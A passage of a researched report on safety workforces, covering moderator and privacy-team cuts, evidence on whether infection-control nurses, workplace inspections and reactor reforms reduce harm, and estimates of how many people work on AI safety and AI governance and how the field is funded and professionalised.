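Twitter had mostly kept its routine reviewers, whereas Meta and TikTok are now automating routine reviewing. TikTok told reporters that it was moving resources from "legacy frontline tasks" to more skilled jobs. If so, the workforce could become both smaller and more professional. Staff in Dublin dispute this. Their union's open letter, quoted by infoLibre, lists people who write the rules and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism among those at risk. Meta and TikTok each once claimed to have 40,000 safety workers, but it is unclear how many of them remain.

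### Smaller privacy teams

Privacy teams also seem to be shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure information systems, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Half of the respondents expected budget cuts in the next twelve months, but fewer respondents had seen their budget cut than had predicted it a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns* (2026).

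The median can also fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose five companies with privacy teams of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 people answer a survey, so the median is 8. If they answer again the next year with teams of the same size, and two companies with teams of 3 and 4 join them, the median falls to 5. ISACA's survey covers whichever professionals respond, so a larger share of small organisations may explain some of the fall. Measuring the rest would require surveying the same employers in both years.

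Automation may reduce these teams further. In May 2025 Meta was planning to have AI do most of its internal reviews of privacy and other risks in new features, work previously done almost entirely by people, according to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

### What protects safety jobs

A staffing mandate protects only the posts it requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum number of licensed reactor operators, so a power company cannot cut below it to save money. European data protection law requires many organisations to have one data protection officer, so an organisation that cuts its privacy team from eight people to one still complies. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to appoint compliance officers and publish data on their moderators, but it does not set a minimum number of moderators. Posts that depend on a mandate are also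 at risk if the mandate ends, as American radiation biologists found.

Liability protects safety jobs when employers expect more safety staff to mean smaller payments. American railroads had good reason to expect this after 1908, but TikTok may see a weaker link between staffing and payments. Its Irish company cut 600 staff in 2025 while the money set aside for legal claims rose above €900 million, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026). This is imperfect evidence, because moderators could not have prevented some of those claims. In May 2025, for example, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China.

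Outside funding helps protect safety jobs if the funder would lose money when safety fails. A factory owner who is short of cash can't dismiss the insurer's boiler inspector without losing the insurance. Covalen's moderators also worked for an outside company, but their jobs depended on Meta's budget. Government funding has offered only partial protection, and the Environmental Protection Agency lost staff in the 1980s and again in 2025.

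Continuing danger and rising demand are weaker protection against job cuts. TikTok cut its European moderators while it was gaining users. The global computer security workforce grew by 8.7 percent in 2023 but hardly at all in 2024, although security workers considered that year's threats the worst in five years, according to Security Management's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024). A professional association doesn't seem to help much either, since the one for trust and safety was two years old when the large cuts began.

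### Fields that disappeared

The fields in the first table are a biased sample because they all still exist. Historians write about boiler inspectors and health physicists partly because those occupations lasted long enough to have societies, journals and archives.

The workforce that fixed the Year 2000 problem was temporary. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. In the late 1990s, companies and governments around the world assigned programmers, testers and managers to find and correct the dates. The field had full-time specialists, consultants and conferences, and in the United States a presidential council coordinated the work. The deadline passed without major failures, and within months most of these people had moved to other jobs.

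Leaving out fields that dissolved can badly distort a forecast. Suppose twenty new safety occupations appear. Thirty years later, eight survive with an average of 50,000 workers each, and the other twelve have dissolved. Someone who studied only the survivors would predict 50,000 workers for the next new field, but the average for all twenty is 20,000. They would also overestimate how well early growth predicts survival, because they would miss fields like Year 2000 remediation, which was growing quickly in 1998 but later dissolved.

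## Does a larger safety workforce reduce harm?

TikTok cut its human moderators for the European Union by 41 percent in under two years. How much this hurt users depends on how much harm the moderators had been preventing, and few safety fields have measured how much harm their staff prevent. Comparing well-staffed organisations with poorly staffed ones can mislead, because dangerous organisations often hire more safety staff, and more staff find more problems. The best studies cover hospital infections, workplace injuries and unplanned reactor shutdowns, which happen often enough to count.

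### Infection control nurses

In the 1960s American hospitals set up programmes to track infections caught in hospital and stop them spreading. Nobody knew how well the programmes worked, so in the early 1970s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC ("nosocomial" means acquired in hospital). Its researchers reviewed the records of more than 339,000 patients admitted to a random sample of 338 hospitals in 1970 and in 1975–76.

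*The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) estimated that the best programmes reduced infection rates by 32 percent. At hospitals without effective programmes, rates rose by 18 percent. According to CDC's *Public Health Focus*, the best programmes had organised surveillance with vigorous control efforts, at least one full-time infection control nurse for every 250 beds, a trained physician and, for surgical wounds, reports to surgeons on their infection rates.

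Only 0.2 percent of hospitals had programmes that worked against all four main types of infection, or about one hospital in a sample of 338. The 32 percent figure therefore probably combines separate estimates for each type. Nationally, programmes were preventing only about 6 percent of roughly 2 million infections a year.

In 1985 dollars, the programmes cost about $60,000 per 250 beds, or $243 million for all American hospitals, while infections cost about $4 billion. Preventing 6 percent of infections would cover the cost of the programmes, and preventing 32 percent would save more than five times that amount.

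The hospitals in SENIC chose their own programmes, so the study was not an experiment. Haley and colleagues adjusted for other differences between hospitals and their patients, but managers who pay for an infection control nurse may also take hygiene more seriously in ways that were never recorded. The study also can't separate the nurse's effect from the effects of the physician and the reports to surgeons.

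A follow-up survey in 1983 suggests that extra activity is not enough. Hospitals had substantially increased their surveillance and control work, yet the share of infections they prevented had risen only from 6 to 9 percent. CDC blamed missing components, including too few nurses and too few trained physicians. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) reports that the share of hospitals giving individual surgeons their own infection rates had fallen from 19 to 13 percent.

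Hospitals used the ratio of one nurse to 250 beds for decades, although patients became sicker and treatments more complicated. Later figures are mostly much lower:

| Year | Source of the ratio | Beds per infection control specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | SENIC | 250 |
| 2001 | Expert panel | 100 to 125 |
| 2016 | World Health Organization | 250 at most, preferably 100 |
| 2018 | Median in a US survey | 80 occupied beds |
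| 2025 | Average in a US survey | 103 |
| 2026 | Current US recommendation | 69 to 100 |

The 2001 figure comes from a Korean study, *Impact of national policy on hand hygiene promotion activities in hospitals*, and the last two come from *Performance Improvement in Healthcare Facility Measles Management* (Reese and Crapanzano-Sigafoos, 2026). At one specialist per 69 beds, a hospital needs 3.6 times as many specialists as SENIC recommended. The figure of 69 came from a large health system that measured its specialists' workload, not from a new study of how many infections they prevent.

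Talbot, Baliga and colleagues (2025) write for four American professional societies in *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* that bed numbers alone are "no longer useful" for setting infection control staff levels. A hospital that transplants organs needs more infection control staff than one of the same size that does not, and outpatient clinics add work without adding beds.

One of those societies, the Association for Professionals in Infection Control and Epidemiology (APIC), has built a staffing calculator that takes such differences into account. APIC's *Hospitals that are Understaffed for Infection Prevention and Control Have Higher Rates* (2024) reports that 79 percent of 390 hospitals had fewer specialists than the calculator recommended. A quarter of the understaffed hospitals had elevated rates of urinary infections from catheters, compared with 7 percent of the others.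 This does not show that understaffing caused the infections, because poorly run hospitals may have both too few specialists and too many infections. APIC's president nonetheless said the study "lays to rest any doubt" about the need for enough staff. APIC also has an interest in the finding, because it represents the specialists whom hospitals would hire.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* (Malheiro, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) analysed 18,261 patients in 119 Portuguese hospitals. Hospitals with more infection control staff per bed had more recorded infections after surgery, although those with the most infection control nurses had fewer catheter infections on medical wards. Malheiro and colleagues suggest that specialists find infections others would miss, or that hospitals hire them because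 infection rates are already high. In Turkey, *Evaluation of the implementation of WHO infection prevention and control core components* found that intensive care units at hospitals with stronger programmes tended to have fewer infections, but most of the differences could have been due to chance.

### Inspections by lottery

Random selection can deal with much of this problem, and some workplace inspectors have used it. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces in high-injury industries, which inspectors had picked at random, with 409 similar workplaces. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, a 2024 article by Levine and his co-authors in The Regulatory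 Review. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

The state randomly chose which workplaces to inspect. Levine and colleagues did not have the list the inspectors had drawn from, so they compared the inspected workplaces with uninspected firms in the same industry and region. Because this comparison group was not random, the Department of Labor's review of the study rates the evidence as "moderate".

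A larger study used properly random selection. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal inspectorate, drew up yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose some at random for inspection. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over about four years, the chosen workplaces had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not chosen. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

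Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, give a figure three times as high for the same programme: 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the gap arises because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. By the end of the third year after the draw, it had visited 78 percent of the chosen workplaces and 24 percent of the others, as the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues shows. A rough correction is

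effect of an inspection = difference in injuries ÷ difference in share inspected

or 3 percent ÷ 0.54, which is about 5.6 percent. The longer period and other changes in method presumably explain the rest. A fair reading is that an inspection prevents somewhere between 4 and 9 percent of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace for several years.

Inspections look like good value even at the low end of the estimated benefit. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented between 0.8 and 2.4 serious injuries, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per injury prevented. The Regulatory Review article values 16,000 prevented injuries at nearly $1 billion, or about $60,000 each. These costs leave out what employers spent on repairs and new equipment, which could be much more than OSHA spent on the inspection.

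The injury figures come from the employers. An inspected firm might report fewer injuries to avoid another visit, or report more because the inspector criticised its records. Johnson and colleagues focused on serious injuries partly because employers report them more accurately.

Where inspectors go may matter as much as how many there are. OSHA picked workplaces by their past injury rates. Johnson and colleagues calculate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used computer models to find the workplaces where a visit would help most. Self-reported injury rates can also make a firm that hides its injuries look safe. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) had already argued that these rates send inspectors to many firms that follow all the rules while more serious dangers elsewhere go unnoticed.

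Inspections also do little to prevent some kinds of harm. The Mercatus Center, a research centre sceptical of regulation, points out that transport accidents and violence were the two leading causes of death at work, and that OSHA's standards generally covered the causes of less than half of all workplace deaths. More inspectors would probably not prevent many fatal lorry crashes.

### Reactors after Three Mile Island

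Unplanned reactor outages happen when equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake. Most begin with a scram, a rapid automatic shutdown that puts heavy stress on the plant. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) followed 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991. The average risk of an unplanned outage was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in the years up to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91.

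The safety workforce grew over the same period. Between 1979 and 1989, the number of training staff increased eightfold while the number of reactors grew by two thirds, so there were almost five times as many trainers per reactor. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the power companies founded after the accident, had more than 400 employees by 1985.

David and colleagues could not prove that the reforms caused the improvement, but they give two reasons to think they did. Reactors usually improve fastest when they are new, but these improved faster in or near their second decade, after the reforms had time to take effect. The plants with the worst records, which regulators and INPO had most reason to watch, also improved the most. Unusually bad records tend to improve by chance alone, but if chance explained the pattern, unusually good records should have worsened, and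 they mostly stayed the same.

It is much harder to say which reform deserves the credit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept several plants shut for years in the late 1980s because it thought they were unsafe, which gave other owners a strong reason to improve. Devanney, in another essay on nuclear power, gives most of the credit to INPO's experienced inspectors, but says that a plant could hardly get insurance without joining INPO. If so, we can't tell whether plants listened to their peers or to their insurers. The NRC and INPO also work closely together, and jointly wrote the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an official account of American nuclear safety.

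Owners also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. At the 27 plants whose outage risk fell significantly, shorter losses of production saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. Hausman (2014) studied the sale of about half of American reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The safety record at these plants was at least as good as elsewhere, although critics had expected the new owners to neglect safety. Hausman attributes this to the fact that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. However, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects problems in this kind of research and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, with no significant effect in data from before 2008.

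Some separate evidence supports regulation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors with longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. But a long review may mean that local opponents were watching the plant closely, and they may have kept watching after it opened.

The improvement continued into the 2000s. The NRC counted almost 2.5 significant safety events per reactor in 1985 and 0.1 in 2007. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputes the regulator's account of its success and reports that some "high priority" safety issues had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years.

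Outage figures can also miss the most serious danger. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's Unit 1 had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors, even though it had the same valve flaw as Unit 2, the reactor that melted.

### Safety work that changes nothing

Suppose the pump manufacturer hires a fourth safety officer, who spends the year updating risk assessments that nobody on the factory floor reads. The company now has a third more safety officers, but its presses are as dangerous as before. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activity meant to manage safety ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). It argues that safety work is mainly a performance, and may or may not prevent injuries.

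*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, lists four kinds of safety work. Social work is affirming that safety matters, demonstrated work is proving it to outsiders, administrative work is setting and following rules, and physical work is changing the workplace. A new safety officer's risk assessments are administrative work, while fitting a better guard on a machine press would be physical work.

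In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds and found it hard to bring about physical changes. The professionals often could not say what a task was for, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. An ethnography can show in detail how this happens, but not how common it is.

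Edelman's account of how compliance jobs arise suggests why employers would pay for such work. If a law is vague, visible effort may satisfy it. In symbolic compliance, an organisation has the committee, policy and officer that a court or inspector expects to see, but the danger remains. Talbot and colleagues describe how this could happen in hospitals. Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programmes, require an "active" infection control programme without defining "active". A hospital with a committee and the required reports may qualify, while another reviews every infection for mistakes and changes how its staff work. Both could have the same number of infection control staff.

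Government inspectors may encourage paperwork if they check a firm's management system instead of its machines. Provan and Rae were due to ask inspectors what evidence they had that checking management systems protects workers, in the session *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, held by the Australian workplace safety regulator Comcare.

Administrative work can prevent harm. The programmes that did best in SENIC included counting infections and sending the results to surgeons. A surgeon who learns that her patients get more infections than her colleagues' can change what she does in the operating theatre. The new officer's risk assessments fail because they don't reach anyone who will change the presses.

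### Whose job is safety?

A safety department may also make everyone else less careful. Long, in *‘Professional’ Challenges for the Safety ‘Industry’*, reports that some large organisations are merging safety posts into project management because other staff had come to treat safety as the department's job. One executive told Long that safety doesn't work as a "bolt on". This evidence comes from conversations with companies that had already decided to change, so it cannot show whether their workers became safer. Safety associations share the worry, and an international accord that Long quotes calls for primary responsibility to stay with line managers.

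Getting rid of the specialists is also risky, because if safety becomes everybody's job, the people who control the budget may do no more than before. Silbey argues in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that people who talk about "safety culture" often end up blaming the workers with the least authority. A press operator can be careful, but she can't buy a new guard or slow down production.

Some hospitals give a nurse on each ward extra infection control duties and a link to the specialist team. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals*, a review of such schemes, includes a study in which wards with link nurses followed infection control standards better. At a Japanese hospital, the monthly rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, fell from 6.3 to 5.0 percent after link nurses started. The study designs are weak because most of the hospitals had no proper comparison group, and infection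 rates can fall for other reasons.

### Authority, independence and access to decisions

Before the Three Mile Island accident, one engineer's call for clearer instructions to operators had no effect. A second engineer who agreed but had no more authority would probably have made little difference. By contrast, OSHA's inspectors can fine an employer, and the NRC can close a plant. Hausman accepts that commercial incentives probably protect safety only where a strong regulator can shut down unsafe reactors.

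Talbot and colleagues want hospitals to give infection control more authority. They recommend that a physician and an infection control specialist jointly lead each programme, with time set aside for the work and a place in the hospital's leadership. Much of this advice rests on expert opinion, and the Portuguese study only partly supports it. Surgical departments had fewer infections where hospitals had fully invested in making staff feel safe and able to act, but visible support from senior managers made no clear difference.

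It is harder to judge whether independence matters. OSHA's inspectors do not work for the firms they visit, which may be why their visits have an effect. But the lottery compared an inspection with no inspection, not with the same checks made by a company safety officer. INPO is independent of any one plant but belongs to the industry as a whole, and no study has isolated its effect.

### What researchers have not tested

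The strongest evidence supports inspections of dangerous workplaces by outsiders who can impose penalties. Reasonable evidence also supports hospital programmes that combine enough trained staff with measurement, and report the results to people who can act on them. Neither finding shows that doubling an organisation's safety staff would halve harm, or reduce it at all. The first infection control nurse in a hospital may prevent many more infections than the fifth.

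Researchers have done even less to test whether certificates, reporting lines and professional independence reduce harm. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) argues that the whole field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress.

It may be impossible to test directly whether more safety staff prevent rare disasters. Suppose each of 100 reactors has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and extra staff would halve it. The chance of twenty years without an accident at any of them is 37 percent without the extra staff and 61 percent with them. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the extra staff had helped. Hospital infections are common enough for a much better test. A health system that can afford extra infection control nurses for only half its hospitals could choose the hospitals by lottery,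 as OSHA did with its inspections.

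## How many people work on AI safety?

Probably between 1,400 and a few thousand people work full time on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Many more govern, test or secure AI systems in banks, hospitals and other ordinary organisations, usually alongside other duties, but there is no reliable worldwide count of them.

### Counting the specialists

The most detailed public count comes from Stephen McAleese. In September 2025 he listed about 70 organisations doing technical work, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities or studying how they reach their answers, and 45 working on policy, governance or advocacy. He estimated that they had the equivalent of 620 full-time workers in technical work and 489 in non-technical work, or about 1,100 in all. His first estimate, in 2022, was about 400 in all, three quarters of them in technical work.

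McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, to find organisations. He then looked at each one's website, LinkedIn pages and publications, and guessed how many people worked on safety. The largest employer on his lists is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with 75 people. The institute, the European Commission's AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation together account for about an eighth of the total.

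Technical staff grew by 21 percent a year, according to a curve that McAleese fitted to data for 2010 to 2025. For the earlier years, he assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff. Google DeepMind therefore adds 30 safety researchers to the total for 2010, the year it opened, although it must have had far fewer. One researcher active in 2015 remembers at most 30 people in the whole field, compared with McAleese's figure of about 50. These inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. His totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 40 percent a year for the whole field, but that is probably too high, because the newer list includes older organisations he had missed the first time.

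McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, 22 percent below his later estimate. That error is much smaller than the one in the forecast for data protection officers. But McAleese made both this forecast and the later estimate, and part of the difference between them comes from his longer list.

### What the list gets wrong

McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations, so he missed many academics, including some who work on safety without using the label and others who divide their time between safety and other research. Conference papers suggest that this group is large. A language model identified 954 safety papers among those accepted at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026. Only 150 of them (16 percent) had a traceable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, though the true share is higher because the search missed some links. The number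 of papers is also a poor guide to the number of full-time jobs, since a researcher may write one paper on safety and return to another subject. McAleese's lists include a few Chinese groups but leave out others that openly describe their work as AI safety.

The figures for AI companies are the least certain. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people working on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their staff, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where McAleese had found only 25 six months earlier. Hiring can hardly explain an eightfold difference. Olson may have included people who stop customers from misusing the products, while McAleese looked mainly for research teams.

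METR, a non-profit that measures what new AI models can do, had 31 people in 2025, according to McAleese. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, puts the number at 35 in August 2026.

| Organisation | McAleese's figure, 2025 | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | About 200 (Olson, 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, technical staff | 30 | Over 40 |
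| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 10 | About 18 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 25 | About 6, if a quarter of its work counts |
| Apart Research | 50 | 10 or 40, because it appears twice |

The corrections for Berkeley and Cambridge come from people who work there. The Cambridge centre also studies AI ethics and other broad questions, so not all of its work is on AI safety, and the same is probably true of other institutes on the policy list.

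Replacing McAleese's count of 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Olson's 373 would raise his total from about 1,110 to 1,380. Adding the missing academics would raise it further. One critic noticed that McAleese nearly always revises his estimates upward, and calculated that he might be missing a third to a half of the technical field, which would mean it had between 930 and 1,240 people in 2025. McAleese replied that his new assumption about past staffing explained some of those revisions.

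*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates about 400 people, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Its total and technical share match McAleese's for 2022, so the two estimates may not be independent. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, also from 80,000 Hours, puts the field at a few dozen people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It gives the growth as 3,000 percent, which would be more than 50 percent a year.

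The charity has also given a total of "a few thousand" people, but this covers work on all the most important challenges from AI, including the danger that a small group could use it to seize power. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours is fairly confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Todd knows the organisations well but does not list them. The charity has commissioned newer estimates but has not published them, and as of spring 2026 nobody had released a full count for that year.

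Course records offer a rough check on the field's size. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. Either the field probably has more than 1,100 people, or BlueDot probably counts jobs that McAleese would leave out. Otherwise, about nine in ten people in the field would have taken a BlueDot course.

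### AI governance in ordinary organisations

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications needs somebody to check that the system is accurate and lawful. This work is usually called AI governance, and the people who do it belong in a broad count of AI safety workers. The best-known survey of them comes from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) found that 77 percent of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance in the spring of 2024. The share was close to 90 percent among organisations that already used AI.

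The 670 or so respondents did not work for a typical mix of employers. Only 8 percent worked for organisations with fewer than 100 employees, although most businesses are smaller than that. About 65 percent worked for organisations based in North America and 5 percent for ones based in Asia. The 2024 survey probably went to IAPP's own members, since IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) states that the following year's survey did. An organisation that employs a privacy specialist is more likely than most to have someone working on AI governance.

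The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is also a poor guide to the number of staff. Respondents expected their organisations to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the next year, but 78 percent gave a figure between one and ten, so a minority who gave larger figures pulled the average up. Only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need nobody, yet only 8 percent were recruiting an AI governance professional. Stated need is therefore a poor measure of hiring, a weakness that ISC2's workforce gap shared.

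Most employers seem to handle AI governance by giving existing staff extra duties. Privacy departments and legal and compliance departments each had the main responsibility in 22 percent of organisations, and IT departments had it in 17 percent. At the payments company Mastercard, a small central team reviews AI projects and calls in other specialists as needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer. A count of Mastercard's AI governance staff could include or exclude these specialists.

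If all of the roughly 500,000 European organisations with a data protection officer now do some AI governance, and each needs 9.8 people, the total is 4.9 million, nearly as many as ISC2's estimate for computer security worldwide. If each instead has one employee spend a tenth of the week on the work, the total is 50,000 full-time equivalents. The survey cannot narrow this range much, because it did not measure how many hours people spend on AI governance. Employment statistics based on job titles would also miss most of these people, since their titles still refer to privacy, law or IT.

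### Fellowships and their graduates

Many newcomers to AI safety start with a fellowship, typically a few months of paid research or training under a mentor. Kairos and Constellation, which support such programmes, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others will train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Another estimate for the year is 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in technical research alone. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and some don't fill all their places.

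MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work on AI safety and 10 percent founded an organisation in the field. If 80 percent of 2,300 fellows found full-time jobs, the field would gain 1,840 people in a year, which seems unlikely because it is far more than McAleese's entire total for 2025. MATS is unusually prestigious, so other programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows, especially if they are short or remote. Some people may also complete more than one fellowship and be counted twice.

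The AI safety field already receives many more applications than it can use, and one organisation had 670 for a single post. More applicants may be on the way. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) urges listeners to switch to AI safety work immediately because superintelligent AI may be only a year or two away.

### Researchers, managers or money?

Employers nonetheless complain of a shortage. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000, and its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money it needs but cannot find enough suitable people, according to 金融界. Barnes would like the team to be many times larger. Her account is better evidence of a shortage than ISC2's workforce gap, because METR has the money to hire. But AI companies pay some researchers millions of dollars, so METR may struggle to hire skilled people even if there are plenty.

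Experienced researchers seem to be much scarcer than beginners. Hiring managers have said in interviews that they have too few senior staff to supervise newcomers, so they look for people who can work alone from the start. For example, an organisation with four experienced researchers, each with time to supervise two beginners, can employ at most eight beginners, however many apply. Hiring a research manager who can supervise six more would raise the limit to 14, whereas another fellowship programme would only add applicants.

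Organisations also struggle to hire people who can run things. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. 80,000 Hours uses this example to argue that more people should recruit and train others instead of doing research. The charity does recruiting itself, but other organisations describe the same difficulty.

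Employers cause part of the shortage. Some would rather leave a post empty for months than risk hiring the wrong person. One experienced applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. People from government and business say AI safety organisations often misjudge their experience or expect them to know the field's vocabulary.

Newer programmes aim at this older group. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, a course for technical people moving into policy, and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders. It is too early to know how many participants will stay in the field.

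Much of the field has plenty of money, but only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per person, that would pay for 4,000 people for a year, more than three times McAleese's total. However, grants also pay for computing, courses and events. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to distribute more than $30 million in the first year. In May 2026, it extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied.

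Critics have asked why, if grantmakers are so scarce, funders do not give more to established organisations that could spend another $10 million at once. A Coefficient Giving manager replied that some of those organisations want money from other donors, that some extra projects fall below the funder's standard, and that its staff have no time to investigate the rest. The first two reasons have little to do with a shortage of grantmakers, so hiring more would release only some of the money. Lobbying groups, by contrast, are still seriously short of funds, according to some of their supporters.

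### The new money of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could greatly increase the money available for AI safety. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion, and it then let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the opening price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund.

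The money will take time to reach employers, and much of it may go to other causes. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' promises are not legally binding. Charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If the founders spent 2 percent of the promised sum on AI safety each year, that would be $2.2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. Grantmakers would have even more money to distribute, but organisations would still need senior staff to supervise new hires.

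Some people in the field also worry that donors who grew rich from Anthropic will favour research that suits the company. American steelmakers and nuclear power companies paid for safety work too, but their safety staff did not rely on donations from people whose wealth rose with the industry's share prices.

That wealth could also fall quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter put the chance at 10 percent or more. Chen suspects that several other large donors to AI safety also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so their gifts could shrink at the same time. An 80 percent fall would reduce the founders' promise from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Spending 2 percent of that each year would still pay for about 1,800 people, but organisations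 that had hired based on the higher figure would have to lay off most of their new staff.

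## How far has AI safety become a profession?

Money can create AI safety jobs, but a profession also needs shared training, an association and some control over who does the work. In late 2026 AI safety has full-time jobs, courses and several private certificates, but no licence or agreed code of ethics. People from at least five occupations claim all or a large part of the work as their own.

Specialists who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI have fewer credentials than people who govern AI in ordinary organisations, but a larger share of the specialists do the work full time.

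| Mark of a profession | Preventing severe harm | Governing AI in ordinary organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | Yes, for probably 1,400 people or more | For some, but usually an extra duty |
| Training | Fellowships and introductory courses | Short courses from associations and training companies |
| Association | One young body with no control over entry | Older privacy and IT audit associations |
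| Certificate | None in general use | Several since 2024 |
| Licence | None | None |
| Code of ethics | None that the field shares | A British consortium is to write a voluntary one |
| Recognised claim to the work | Disputed | Disputed |

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It brings researchers together but does not require them to pass an exam.

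### Certificates from older professions

The best-known certificate comes from the privacy profession. IAPP (2024) launched the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate in March 2024, when more than 4,000 people had already signed up for the training. According to IAPP, candidates have two and three-quarter hours to answer 100 questions, 85 of which count towards the score.

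It is unclear how many people hold the certificate. The data and AI company Further (2026) put the number at around 2,000 worldwide. That figure comes from a press release about its own staff completing the training, so the company had a reason to make the certificate look rare. The news site AlgeriaTech gives fewer than 4,000. Neither is an official count. Even 4,000 holders would be fewer than one for every 100 European organisations with a data protection officer.

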